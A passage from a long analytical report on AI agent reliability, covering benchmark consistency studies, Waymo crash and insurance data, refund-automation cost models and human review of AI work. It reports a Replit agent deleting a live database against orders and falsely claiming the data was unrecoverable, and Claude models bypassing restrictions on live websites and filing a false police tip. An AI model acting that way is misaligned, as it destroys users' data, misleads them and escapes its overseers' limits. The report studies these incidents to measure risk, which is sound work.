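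| Robustness | Accuracy under changed conditions divided by normal accuracy | Already high for tool faults and new formats; modest gains for reworded instructions |
| Safety | Share of tasks with no broken rule, and how serious the violations are | Far fewer violations in recent models |

Each task's score for producing the same result across runs is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. Five successes in five runs score 1, four score 0.36, and three score 0.04. The overall reliability score averages consistency, predictability and robustness. The researchers left safety out of the average so that good scores elsewhere couldn't obscure a rare catastrophe.

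Accuracy climbed steadily, but overall reliability rose only moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task. On τ-bench, the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds, which are errors that would hurt the refund firm.

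How far reliability lags accuracy depends on whether improvement is measured in points or proportionally. The lowest-ranked agent on the tracker succeeded on 16.7% of attempts and had a reliability score of 0.69, while the highest-ranked succeeded on 74.6% and scored 0.87. The gap is 58 points in accuracy and 18 in reliability. Proportionally, the lowest-ranked agent failed 3.3 times as often as the highest-ranked and was 2.4 times as far from a perfect reliability score, so reliability still lags, but by much less.

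An agent that always fails also gets a perfect consistency score, because its result is the same each time. The agent that succeeded on 16.7% of attempts scored 0.80, while one that succeeded on 50.3% scored 0.55. The score tends to fall as agents go from usually failing to sometimes succeeding, and rises again only when they succeed most of the time. This may explain part of the flat trend over 24 months.

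The researchers corrected two problems before the final version. Their original formula gave a score of zero to every task with mixed results, and agents could find some of GAIA's answers in nearby files or on websites. The general pattern remained after both corrections.

The study is also limited to two benchmarks, with one software setup for each, and relies on an AI model to judge safety violations. Where possible, the researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' output, which may make the agents look more consistent than they would be in normal use.

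Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers trained their models for calibration and safety and gave less attention to consistency. If so, consistency lags partly for that reason and could improve quickly once developers work on it.

### Whether enough ability makes reliability redundant

Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, but they reply that current agents are far from perfect, so reliability may not follow automatically from rising accuracy. Of two agents that both succeed 80% of the time, one may always fail the same fifth of its tasks, which a firm could route to staff, while the other fails at random.

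Their formula shows when the objection starts to matter. If an agent succeeds on a share a of its attempts, its average score for getting the same result each time is at least (2a − 1)². At 80% accuracy the score can be anywhere from 0.36 to 1, but at 99% it must be at least 0.96. The refund agent already has 99% accuracy on ordinary errors, so the firm would learn little more by measuring this kind of consistency.

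High accuracy does much less to guarantee the other dimensions. An agent that is right 99% of the time may be just as confident when it is wrong, which makes its errors hard for staff to find. Its accuracy may fall when customers phrase their requests in unfamiliar ways. Its errors may also range from misspelt names to leaked bank details.

### Repeated runs of newer models

Several studies from the second half of 2026 repeated tasks with newer models, and their results conflict. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) had 18 models attempt 507 business tasks, including refunds, booking changes and insurance claims, 20 times each. Automatic checks compare the final records with the correct ones, so an agent that updates the wrong customer's order fails even if its message sounds right.

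| Model | Success on one run | Success on all 20 runs | Second figure as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 71% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% | 80% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 31% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.3% | 11.8% | 25% |

Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, success on a single run rose by a quarter, but the share of tasks completed on all 20 runs quadrupled. For OpenAI's models, then, consistency improved much faster than accuracy, which counts against the claim that it lags behind. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same success rate on a single run, but GPT-6 Astra completed all 20 runs on more than twice as many tasks. This supports Princeton's other claim, that accuracy alone doesn't determine reliability.

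Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026), in *APIFlow-Bench*, also found that the strongest models have become consistent. The researchers, from the software company Postman, ran 19 models five times on each of 467 tasks that require a series of linked requests to other software. The leading models' success rates fell by 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points when they had to succeed on all five runs, compared with 26.3 points for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. All 19 models scored within seven points of each other when at least one success in five runs was enough, but the gap between best and worst was 44 points when all five runs had to succeed. This supports the view that models eventually become consistent as they become more capable, at least on well-defined tasks.

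The failures were also concentrated, as in the halving model. After the researchers set aside suspect tasks, 77% of failed runs left the data in the correct final state and went wrong only in the answer the agent returned. Fixing that kind of failure would remove most of the remaining failures.

Results from other benchmarks favour a lag. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), models attempted identical tasks, and the share of tasks whose result varied between runs ranged from 18% for GPT-Sol to 46% for Claude Sonnet. In a larger set of 87 tasks, 24 succeeded at least once in five runs, but only 12 succeeded in all five. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) describes agents that carried out machine-learning projects, such as estimating the distances of galaxies. In 42% of the combinations of task and agent setup, the agent finished in some runs but not in others. That share ranged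 from 18% to 72% across tasks, so a model that is consistent on refunds may not be consistent on research.

*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents correctly choose to go ahead with an analysis, divert it or stop, and its results are mixed. On the tasks where the agent should stop, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all three runs of every task that it solved at least once. Claude Sonnet 5 was more consistent on these tasks than on those where it should go ahead, while GLM-5.3-Flash was less consistent. On the tasks where the agent should divert the work, 11 of 13 agents never succeeded on all three runs of any task, and the best agent did so on 11% of them. An agent can therefore improve quickly overall and still make almost no progress on one kind of decision.

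Even 20 runs reveal little about later nines. An agent with a 97% chance of success on a task would pass all 20 runs 54% of the time, so an agent with a clean record could still have a failure rate hundreds of times higher than the severe-harm rate the firm needs to know. These studies show that the best agents are becoming consistent at the level of one or two nines, but not whether the fourth or fifth nine will arrive as quickly.

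### How long the firm might have to wait

Suppose the refund agent's severe-harm rate were 1 in 3,333, the highest rate consistent with a clean trial of 10,000 cases. The agent would lose money until the rate fell to the break-even level of 1 in 12,700, a 3.8-fold cut, or about 0.58 of a nine. If severe harms followed METR's trend, at 14 to 24 months per nine, the firm would wait roughly 8 to 14 months to break even. If they fell half as fast, it would wait about 17 to 28 months.

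None of the evidence shows that severe harms follow that trend. The closest evidence is the drop in rule violations at Princeton, but most of those violations were much less serious than a leaked bank account. Severe harms could fall faster because developers work especially hard to prevent them, or more slowly because each one has a different cause.

The firm could also be waiting unnecessarily. If the true error rate is already 1 in 100,000, an eight-month delay costs it $27.6 million in lost savings. The 98,000-case test that would show the agent is worth deploying costs about $430,000, including staff time to check the results. Even if the agent fails, the firm could afford to repeat the test with every new version.

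## Checking the forecast against systems already in use

Benchmarks mostly show how quickly agents gain their first two or three nines of reliability. To see how later nines arrive, researchers need a machine that has operated among the public for years, with records of both its failures and how much it was used. Driverless cars have the longest such record. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. That is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it was no worse than human drivers.

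### Insurance claims

Swiss Re, a company that insures insurers, led two studies of Waymo's cars in partnership with Waymo. Both studies count liability claims, in which someone seeks payment from the insurer of the driver they hold responsible, so they measure something close to crashes that were the driver's fault. The human baseline comes from Swiss Re's claims data on private cars, adjusted for mileage and for the zip codes where Waymo drove.

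The first study covered 3.8 million miles in San Francisco and Phoenix. According to Waymo, its cars had 0.78 property damage claims per million miles, 76% below the human rate of 3.26. They had no injury claims, while human drivers had 1.11 per million miles. The counts are small, since Waymo's cars had only three property claims, and human drivers would have had about twelve property claims and four injury claims over the same distance. Still, the rule of three puts Waymo's injury rate below 0.79 claims per million miles, which is under the human rate.

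The second study, Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024), covered 25.3 million miles in four cities. It reports nine property claims against an expected 78 for human drivers, a reduction of 88%, and two injury claims against an expected 26, a reduction of 92%. Both injury claims were still open at the time. Swiss Re also compared Waymo with cars from 2018–2021 that had automatic emergency braking and similar aids, and the reductions were almost as large, at 86% for property claims and 90% for injury claims.

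The property claim rate fell from 0.78 per million miles in the first study to 0.36 in the second, but the first rate rests on only three claims. If the true rate had been 0.36 all along, Waymo would have had about a 15% chance of three or more claims in its first 3.8 million miles. The studies show convincingly that Waymo has fewer claims than human drivers, but they are much weaker evidence that its rate was falling.

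### Crashes per mile

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US car insurers, made a comparison without Waymo's involvement. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started from the crash reports that the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, requires from operators of automated cars. These include minor scrapes that human drivers wouldn't report to the police, so comparing raw counts makes the cars look far worse than people. The researchers read each crash description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash. They judged that 22% of the 736 crashes on public roads from 2021 to 2024 would probably or possibly have been reported.

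Waymo's cars had 64 of those crashes in about 50 million miles without a human driver. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for people driving in the same areas. The human rate comes from police crash records and federal mileage estimates, and both rates exclude freeways. Waymo's rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix and 35% below it in San Francisco, but 3% above it in Austin, where Waymo had only two such crashes.

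Crashes with injuries were 81% less common for Waymo than for human drivers, but this slightly overstates the software's safety because nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside to be hurt. The researchers also note that the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so a car that beats it isn't necessarily as safe as a careful driver.

Waymo's own figures, which it updated in September 2026, cover more than five times as many miles:

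| Outcome per million miles, to June 2026 | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes with any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Crashes with an airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Waymo takes its crashes from the same NHTSA reports. For the human benchmark, it uses police records and mileage from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also adjusts for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the human injury rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%. The choice of baseline changes the estimated reduction by several percentage points, but no reasonable choice eliminates Waymo's advantage.

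Which crashes are counted matters more for the absolute rate. The IIHS researchers put Waymo's injury crashes at 0.28 per million miles, compared with Waymo's own figure of 0.67, partly because they left out crashes in which someone complained of pain and then went home.

### Whether Waymo's rate is still falling

Waymo publishes running totals, so older miles dilute any recent change. Subtracting each release from the next gives the rate for each new block of miles. The first release covers 127 million miles, for which Waymo reported an injury rate of 0.74 and an airbag rate of 0.31. The later blocks are calculated from the September figures and Waymo's totals to December 2025 and March 2026.

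| Block of driverless miles | Injury crashes per million miles | Airbag crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| First 127 million | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| Next 44 million, to December 2025 | about 0.64 | about 0.21 |
| Next 50 million, to March 2026 | about 0.68 | about 0.36 |
| Next 51 million, to June 2026 | about 0.53 | about 0.28 |

The three later blocks combined have an injury rate of about 0.62, a sixth below the first block's. Chance alone would produce a drop that large about one time in eight. Most of the drop comes from San Francisco, where the human benchmark also fell, from 7.91 to 6.71, which suggests that Waymo expanded onto easier streets. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes compared with people driving the same roads barely changed, from 81.4% to 82.1%. The airbag rate was nearly flat. In the IIHS data, Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes fell from 1.75 per million miles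 in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, but there were only 16 such crashes in 2023, so this drop could also be chance.

The midpoints of the first block and the later blocks are about a year apart. If injury crashes kept falling by a sixth a year, another nine of reliability would take roughly 13 years, more than twice as long as METR's estimate for Tesla's self-driving system implied. That is a crude extrapolation from a noisy trend, but a simple forecast from the early record would have suggested the opposite.

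Much of the slowness probably has little to do with the software. Of the 183 injury crashes that Waymo's figures imply, 88 were front-to-rear collisions, 48% fewer than human drivers would have had, and 15 were at intersections, 96% fewer. Teoh and colleagues found that in 13 of 15 front-to-rear collisions between a driverless Waymo and one other vehicle, the other vehicle hit the Waymo. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In one, an SUV tried to drive around a Waymo on a freeway and hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet.

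If Waymo eliminated every injury crash except the front-to-rear ones, its rate would only halve, a gain of about a third of a nine. Its cars can brake more gently and leave more room, but they can't stop other people from driving into them. Other drivers therefore limit how far the overall rate can fall, and as it approaches that limit, its trend is a poor measure of how fast Waymo's own mistakes are declining. Liability claims would be a better measure, since they leave out most crashes that were someone else's fault, but the published claims studies stop at 25.3 million miles.

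The most severe crashes may have declined faster. Waymo's percentages imply three crashes with a serious injury or death in the first 127 million miles and none in the next 144 million. If the rate had stayed the same, there would be about a one in ten chance that all three happened in the first period. Some recent severe crashes may also not be counted yet, because Waymo needs a police report to put a crash in this category and marks it as unknown until it gets one. The refund firm would benefit from knowing whether severe harms fall faster than ordinary errors, but even 271 million miles of data from the best-documented system of this kind provide only weak evidence that they do.

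### How a rare failure closed the freeways

None of these figures covers the failure that interrupted Waymo's freeway service. Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. In May 2026, after its cars drove into freeway construction zones, California restricted the service and Waymo paused freeway rides across the country. By July, Waymo had recalled almost 3,900 robotaxis over the problem, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). It made changes and began gradually restoring freeway rides in late July.

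On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were slowing traffic. On November 11, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from running or testing driverless cars on freeways and called its freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban*). Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, and its robotaxis still carry passengers on ordinary streets.

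Waymo says that nobody was hurt in the recent incidents and that no cars collided, so a crash rate would not include them. The regulator was responding to what could have happened if the cars had met workers in the closure. Even a rate that included the incidents might have looked reassuring. Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week, or at least 26 million a year, so a hundred such incidents a year would be about one in 260,000 rides.

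The good average didn't help, because it described other roads. Waymo's benchmarks are for surface streets, and the IIHS study excluded freeways altogether.

The repetition probably mattered most. California had already restricted the service once, and Waymo had already changed the cars, yet the cars kept entering construction zones. In simple models of reliability growth, developers remove one kind of failure after another, and every fix works. When a fix fails, a regulator learns that the company doesn't fully understand the fault, and every car in the fleet has it. The restrictions will stay until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

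Bryan Reimer, a research scientist at MIT who studies automated vehicles, told Sataua that Waymo changes its software so constantly that it is hard to draw firm conclusions from older miles. He thinks human drivers are a reasonable starting point, but that robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" as they expand.

Teoh and colleagues think two crashes were enough to shut down other companies' entire programmes, not just their freeway rides. An Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in 2018, and in 2023 a car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

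The firm could add the chance of such a suspension to its budget. Waymo's first freeway pause lasted roughly two months. If a regulator stopped the refund agent for that long, the firm would lose $6.9 million in savings, more than the $6 million it expects to pay for a year of severe harms. A 10% yearly chance of a two-month suspension would cost $690,000 a year on average. Waymo could withdraw from freeways and keep driving elsewhere, but a firm that can't separate its risky cases from the rest would have to stop the agent entirely.

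### Incidents without a denominator

Waymo's record is useful because its crash reports and mileage are both public. US rules require the reports, and Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. Between the first and last of its releases above, injury crashes rose from 94 to 183, but mileage more than doubled, so injury crashes per mile fell.

No national rule requires companies to report mileage, and other robotaxi companies publish little or none. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* counts 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, but there isn't enough mileage data to turn those counts into rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, such as the share that happen at intersections. This method can include every company that files crash reports, but it can't show whether any of them crashes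 often.

Software agents are usually in Cruise's position or worse. The best-known case is from July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted the live database, including records on more than 1,200 executives. It then wrote that the data couldn't be restored, which was false. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began separating the databases its agent uses for development from the live ones.

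The case shows that this failure can happen, and the false message about recovery is worrying in itself because it could have led Lemkin to give up on data he could still retrieve. But we can't calculate a failure rate from this one event without knowing how many similar jobs customers gave the agent. One deletion in ten thousand jobs would be a rate a hundred times higher than one in a million. The number of deletions is also uncertain, because Lemkin posted about his to a large audience as it happened, while a hobbyist who lost a test database probably told nobody.

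Anthropic's October 2026 account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, describes incidents Anthropic found in its own operations, in which its Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, including some that belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

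In July, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little damage. The police were angrier about the two months Anthropic took to find and report it (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*, 2026). If the refund agent developed a new fault that caused severe harm in one case in 10,000, and nobody noticed for two months, the fault would cause 200 extra harms and cost the firm $10 million.

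To calculate a rate from incidents like these, an outsider would need to know how many runs gave the models a chance to act on a live website, and how many of those runs somebody checked. Even then, the rate might not apply to customers, because developers often design evaluations to be difficult or to tempt a model into breaking a rule, so failures should be more common there than in routine work. While internet access is suspended, evaluations also can't show whether Claude has become less likely to take unintended actions on live websites, because it can't reach them.

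A lab that monitors its own agents is in a much better position, because it can count every run. But the rate it can most easily publish is based on alerts. Suppose a lab's monitor raises 500 alerts in 10 million runs, and staff confirm that 100 of them are real. The lab could report one confirmed failure per 100,000 runs. If the monitor catches only half of the real failures, the true rate is one in 50,000. If the lab later makes the monitor more sensitive, the published rate will rise even though the agents haven't changed. A reader therefore needs the number of runs, the definition of a failure and the share of planted failures that the monitor catches. The lab's staff also do different work from its customers, much as the first robotaxi passengers in Phoenix took different roads from those in San Francisco, so the failure rate may be different for customers.

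Few operators publish all this, for ordinary reasons. The number of tasks reveals how much business they do. Tasks also have no common unit, since one might be a database lookup and another a day of programming, whereas miles are all the same length even if some are harder than others. Most public collections of AI incidents, including those that insurers now use, start from news stories and lawsuits, which record failures but not how often the same kind of task succeeded.

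### What carries over to office agents

The most useful thing the refund firm can copy from the car studies is their careful human baseline. Waymo and IIHS both compare the cars with people driving on the same kinds of road, and both correct for crashes that people don't report. The firm's figure for its staff, an ordinary error in 2% of cases, probably counts only the errors that someone found. If a third of the clerks' errors went unnoticed, as happens with injury crashes, the real rate would be about 3%. Reviewers are likely to find more of the agent's mistakes because it leaves a complete log, so a comparison that didn't correct for this would make the agent look worse than it is.

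Office tasks vary even more than roads do, so the firm should learn more from its first month under a new refund policy or in a new country than from another million routine cases.

Refund agents have a rough equivalent of Waymo's floor. Some refunds will go wrong because customers give the wrong account number or lie about a delivery, and a better agent can only partly prevent this. But fraudsters study a refund system and repeat whatever works, whereas other drivers don't usually try to cause crashes with robotaxis. The rate of these refund errors could therefore jump within a week, even if the equivalent rate on the road stays flat for years.

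A single car can do limited damage because it can be in only one place, and a crash usually involves a few people. An office agent works fast enough to change thousands of records before anyone notices. But most of its actions can wait. A car that reaches a construction zone has seconds to choose, and stopping in a traffic lane is itself dangerous, as the robotaxi outage in Wuhan showed. A refund agent that is unsure can leave the case for a clerk, which costs a few dollars and delays the reply.

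The cars also had years to improve while few people depended on them. Teoh and colleagues cite Waymo's figures for driverless miles in Phoenix, which grew from 74,000 in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024. Waymo met many of its rare failures when its fleet was small and each fault could affect only a handful of cars. A refund firm can go from a pilot to a million cases a month by changing a setting. If it does, its customers will discover the kind of failures that Waymo found when it was driving 74,000 miles a year.

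## Deciding which tasks to automate, review or leave to people

A refund firm can let the agent handle some cases alone, have staff review its decisions on others before any money is paid out, and leave the rest to clerks. It assigns each case by comparing the costs of the three options, including the cost of the errors each one lets through.

### The break-even rule

Full automation pays when the agent saves more in running costs than it adds in expected loss, compared with a person doing the same task. The refund agent saves $3.60 a case in running costs and adds $0.15 in expected loss, so it lowers the total cost of a case by $3.45, from $4.65 to $1.20.

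The answer changes if severe harms turn out ten times more common than planned, or ten times as expensive.

| Assumption about severe harms | Agent, per case | Clerk, per case |
|---|---|---|
| As planned | $1.20 | $4.65 |
| Agent causes them ten times as often | $5.70 | $4.65 |
| Each costs $500,000, whoever causes it | $5.70 | $5.10 |

Clerks lose less than the agent when harms become more expensive, because they cause a tenth as many, but their costs still rise.

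Since the cost of an error is often the most disputed number, Lijo (2026), an independent researcher, recommends in *Counting the Bandages* that firms report the error cost at which their decision would change. This is the saving per task divided by the number of extra errors per task. In the refund example, the agent saves $3.60 per case in running costs and $0.30 in ordinary errors, but causes nine extra severe harms per million cases. Dividing $3.90 by nine in a million gives about $433,000. Full automation is therefore cheaper than using clerks as long as the average severe harm costs less than that, which is nearly nine times the firm's planning figure. If losses are heavy-tailed, a few years of records may not be enough to show whether the average is below this threshold.

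### When a check pays

Even if full automation loses money, the firm needn't go back to clerks, because staff can check the agent's work. Checking a case pays when it costs less than the loss it is expected to prevent. If a check costs v and catches a share d of the expected loss L, the firm should check when

d × L > v

Suppose a check costs $1, which buys two and a half minutes of a clerk's time at $4 for ten minutes, and prevents 80% of the expected loss. If the expected loss is $0.80 a case, checking every case prevents $0.64 of it and so loses $0.36 a case. But suppose the riskiest 10% of cases account for 70% of the expected loss, or $0.56 of the $0.80. Checking only those cases costs $0.10 and prevents about $0.45 of loss per case, averaged over all cases.

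| Policy | Running cost | Checking | Remaining loss | Total per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks handle everything | $4.00 | none | $0.65 | $4.65 |
| Agent alone | $0.40 | none | $0.80 | $1.20 |
| Agent, staff check every case | $0.40 | $1.00 | $0.16 | $1.56 |
| Agent, staff check the riskiest 10% | $0.40 | $0.10 | $0.35 | $0.85 |

Selective checking saves the firm about $350,000 a month compared with running the agent alone. If severe harms were ten times as common, checking every case would also save money. The agent's expected loss would be $5.30 a case. Checks would cut that to $1.06, and the total cost would be $2.46, still below the clerks' $4.65.

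With the same figures, the right choice for each case depends on the loss the firm expects if the agent handles it alone. Below $1.25, the agent should work alone, since a $1 check would prevent less than $1 of loss. Between $1.25 and $16.25, staff should check the agent's work. Above $16.25, even a checked agent costs more than a clerk's $4.65, so the clerk should take the case from the start.

Clerks should handle refunds split with a gift card if, as in the earlier testing example, these make up 1% of cases and cause 90% of the severe harms. The agent would then cause severe harm in about one in 1,100 of these cases, an expected loss of $45 per case. Sending them to clerks would save about $410,000 a month if clerks find them no harder than other refunds. Even if clerks caused severe harm in these cases a hundred times as often as usual, each case would cost the firm about $9.60, compared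 with $45.70 for the agent.

These rules leave out some costs of checking. *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, a 2026 paper that models how workers choose between doing a task and delegating it, includes the cost of redoing work when a checker finds an error. If redoing a case costs $4, this adds about three cents per case checked, because errors are rare. Reviewers can also change refunds that were right. If they did this in 0.5% of the cases they checked, at $30 a time, each check would cost an extra $0.15 on average.

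### Telling risky cases apart

Selective checking is worthwhile only if the firm can identify the risky cases. A random 10% of cases would account for 10% of the expected loss, so checking them would cost $0.10 a case and prevent about $0.06 in losses. To break even, the chosen 10% must account for at least 16% of the expected loss.

A firm can decide how to handle a task by asking the agent how confident it is. This helps only if the agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails, a property called discrimination. A well-calibrated agent, whose stated confidence is accurate on average, may still be just as confident when it is wrong. Discrimination has improved less consistently than calibration in recent models.

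Discrimination can matter more than accuracy to the size of the review bill. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, ran 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audits, in which the system reads a patient's record and answers a question such as whether the patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system also stated its confidence. Using half the cases, the researchers chose a confidence threshold below which a case would go to a person, and then tested that threshold on the other half. They calculated the reliability of the whole arrangement as

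R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c is the share of cases the system handles alone, a is its success rate on those cases, and h is the success rate of human review.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 had almost the same accuracy, 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach a reliability target of 76%, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to review and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. Discrimination is the chance that a system is more confident on a randomly chosen success than on a randomly chosen failure, and 50% is no better than guessing. Sonnet 5 scored 68% and GPT-5.4 scored 60%. Across the 16 systems, accuracy and discrimination were essentially unrelated. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five different confidence values, and the only threshold that met the target sent every case to a person.

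The researchers assumed that reviewers get 90% of cases right and didn't measure it. That assumption caps the reliability of any system at 90%, however good its confidence signal is. They calculated that to pass, Sonnet 5's policy needed reviewers who were right 68% of the time, and GPT-5.4's needed 81%. Thresholds chosen on one set of cases often failed on the next, so the researchers aimed five percentage points above the target when choosing them. With that margin, 95% of policies passed on new cases, compared with 46% without it.

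All 16 systems made far more errors than the refund agent, and a confidence score can't separate such rare failures as easily. The score may also flag ordinary errors but miss severe harms. If the 10% of refunds with the lowest confidence accounted for 70% of the loss from ordinary errors but only 10% of the loss from severe harms, checking them would prevent about $0.21 of loss a case instead of $0.45. The firm could add its own signals, such as refund size, payment method and how recently the customer changed bank details.

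Human review can also make decisions worse when the AI is confident. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports an experiment in which participants judged whether statements were true, using an AI's probability estimate. When the AI was very confident, participants were less accurate than the AI alone, mainly because they trusted their own information too much. The best policy was to let the AI decide the confident cases and give the uncertain ones to people. Showing people the AI's estimate on the uncertain cases added almost nothing. Errors in this task were all equally serious, but refund errors vary in size, so a firm may reasonably have a person check a $20,000 payout even when the AI is confident.

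### How well people catch AI errors

The 80% catch rate in the example is probably optimistic. Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of its requests to run commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). In Anthropic's test of human review, people caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), according to the engineering blog Hyrax. The catch rate fell from roughly 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

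At a catch rate of 13.6%, the refund firm should never pay $1 for a check, because using either the agent or a clerk always costs less. It should give cases with an expected loss below $4.25 to the agent and the rest to clerks. A $1 check is the best choice for some cases only if reviewers catch at least 24% of the loss. Clerks with two and a half minutes per refund should do better than Anthropic's testers, since approving a command often takes a second or two. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. Still, the firm should plant errors to measure its reviewers' catch rate before relying on their checks.

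Giving reviewers more to read may not help much. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies on how people check an agent's log of steps. With a typical detailed log, participants missed small errors that had a large effect on the result. Displays that drew attention to the steps gave useful context, but some participants took them as a reason to trust a wrong answer.

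The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did a labelling task with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. In a refund office, a reviewer who can approve with one click but has to fill in a form to object will probably approve too often. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people supervise agents, interviewees described checking less when the stakes seemed low, when they were short of time or when they trusted the AI. One began to check properly again only after an AI had cited an article that didn't exist.

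Reviewers who see the agent's answer first may do worse than they would alone. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) examined clinicians' treatment decisions on cases where the AI was wrong. Clinicians working alone were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for those who saw the AI's answer. When the AI withheld its answer on uncertain cases, accuracy rose only to 55%, and clinicians missed more of the patients who needed treatment. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar problem on 122 questions where an AI had low confidence, the kind of case that selective review sends to people. Seeing the AI's top two answers helped people when the AI was right, but brought no meaningful gain on the 76 questions the AI got wrong.

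### What happens when errors become rare

People are more likely to miss things they seldom see, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. It has turned up in airport baggage screening and radiology. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51% of the cancerous ones, even though the researchers had told them the proportion.

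When cancerous cells were rare, a majority vote of seven students missed more of them than a single student did. If one person is more likely to be wrong than right, a majority of several similar people is wrong even more often. When cancerous cells were more common, voting reduced misses, as it usually does.

Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment on a medical labelling platform where 20% of the cells to be labelled were cancerous. The platform mixed in practice images with known answers and gave feedback on them. When the researchers raised the cancerous share of these practice images to 50%, people missed fewer cancerous cells among the real ones. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also reduced misses. The refund firm could give its reviewers similar practice cases with feedback, making errors much more common in them than in the agent's real work. Blood cells are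 a different task, and 10% is ten times the agent's rate of ordinary errors, so nobody knows how large the effect would be for refunds. The effect probably gets worse as errors become rarer.

A better agent can also make reviewers lazier. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave recruiters AI tools of different quality to help them assess résumés. Collins reports in *Human-AI collaboration* that recruiters with the better tool spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly, while those with the worse tool, which was right 75% of the time, stayed more alert and improved with practice.

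Some of this slackening makes sense. In Lijo's model, a worker checks a draft until another minute of checking is expected to save less than a minute. That happens when the error rate falls below k/(c − R), where k is the average number of minutes needed to find an error, c the minutes lost if an error is missed, and R the minutes needed to repair one. If an error takes 5 minutes to find and 10 to repair, and 600 are lost if it is missed, the threshold is about 0.85%.

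Above the threshold, the best checking time is k × ln(q/q₀), where q is the error rate and q₀ is the threshold. That is about 12 minutes a draft for an AI that errs in 10% of drafts and less than a minute for one that errs in 1%. In both cases, about 0.85% of drafts go out with an error. Cutting the AI's error rate from 10% to 1% therefore saves the worker over eleven minutes a draft but doesn't make the finished work more accurate. Accuracy improves only once the AI's error rate falls below the threshold, where no checking is needed.

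Underestimating the error rate wastes more time than overestimating it. A worker who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are loses up to 6.7k minutes a draft (33.5 minutes in this example), including the time lost when missed errors come back, while one who thinks they are ten times more common than they are loses 1.4k minutes (about 7 minutes). These results assume that a steady search finds errors at a constant rate, and the formulas fail otherwise.

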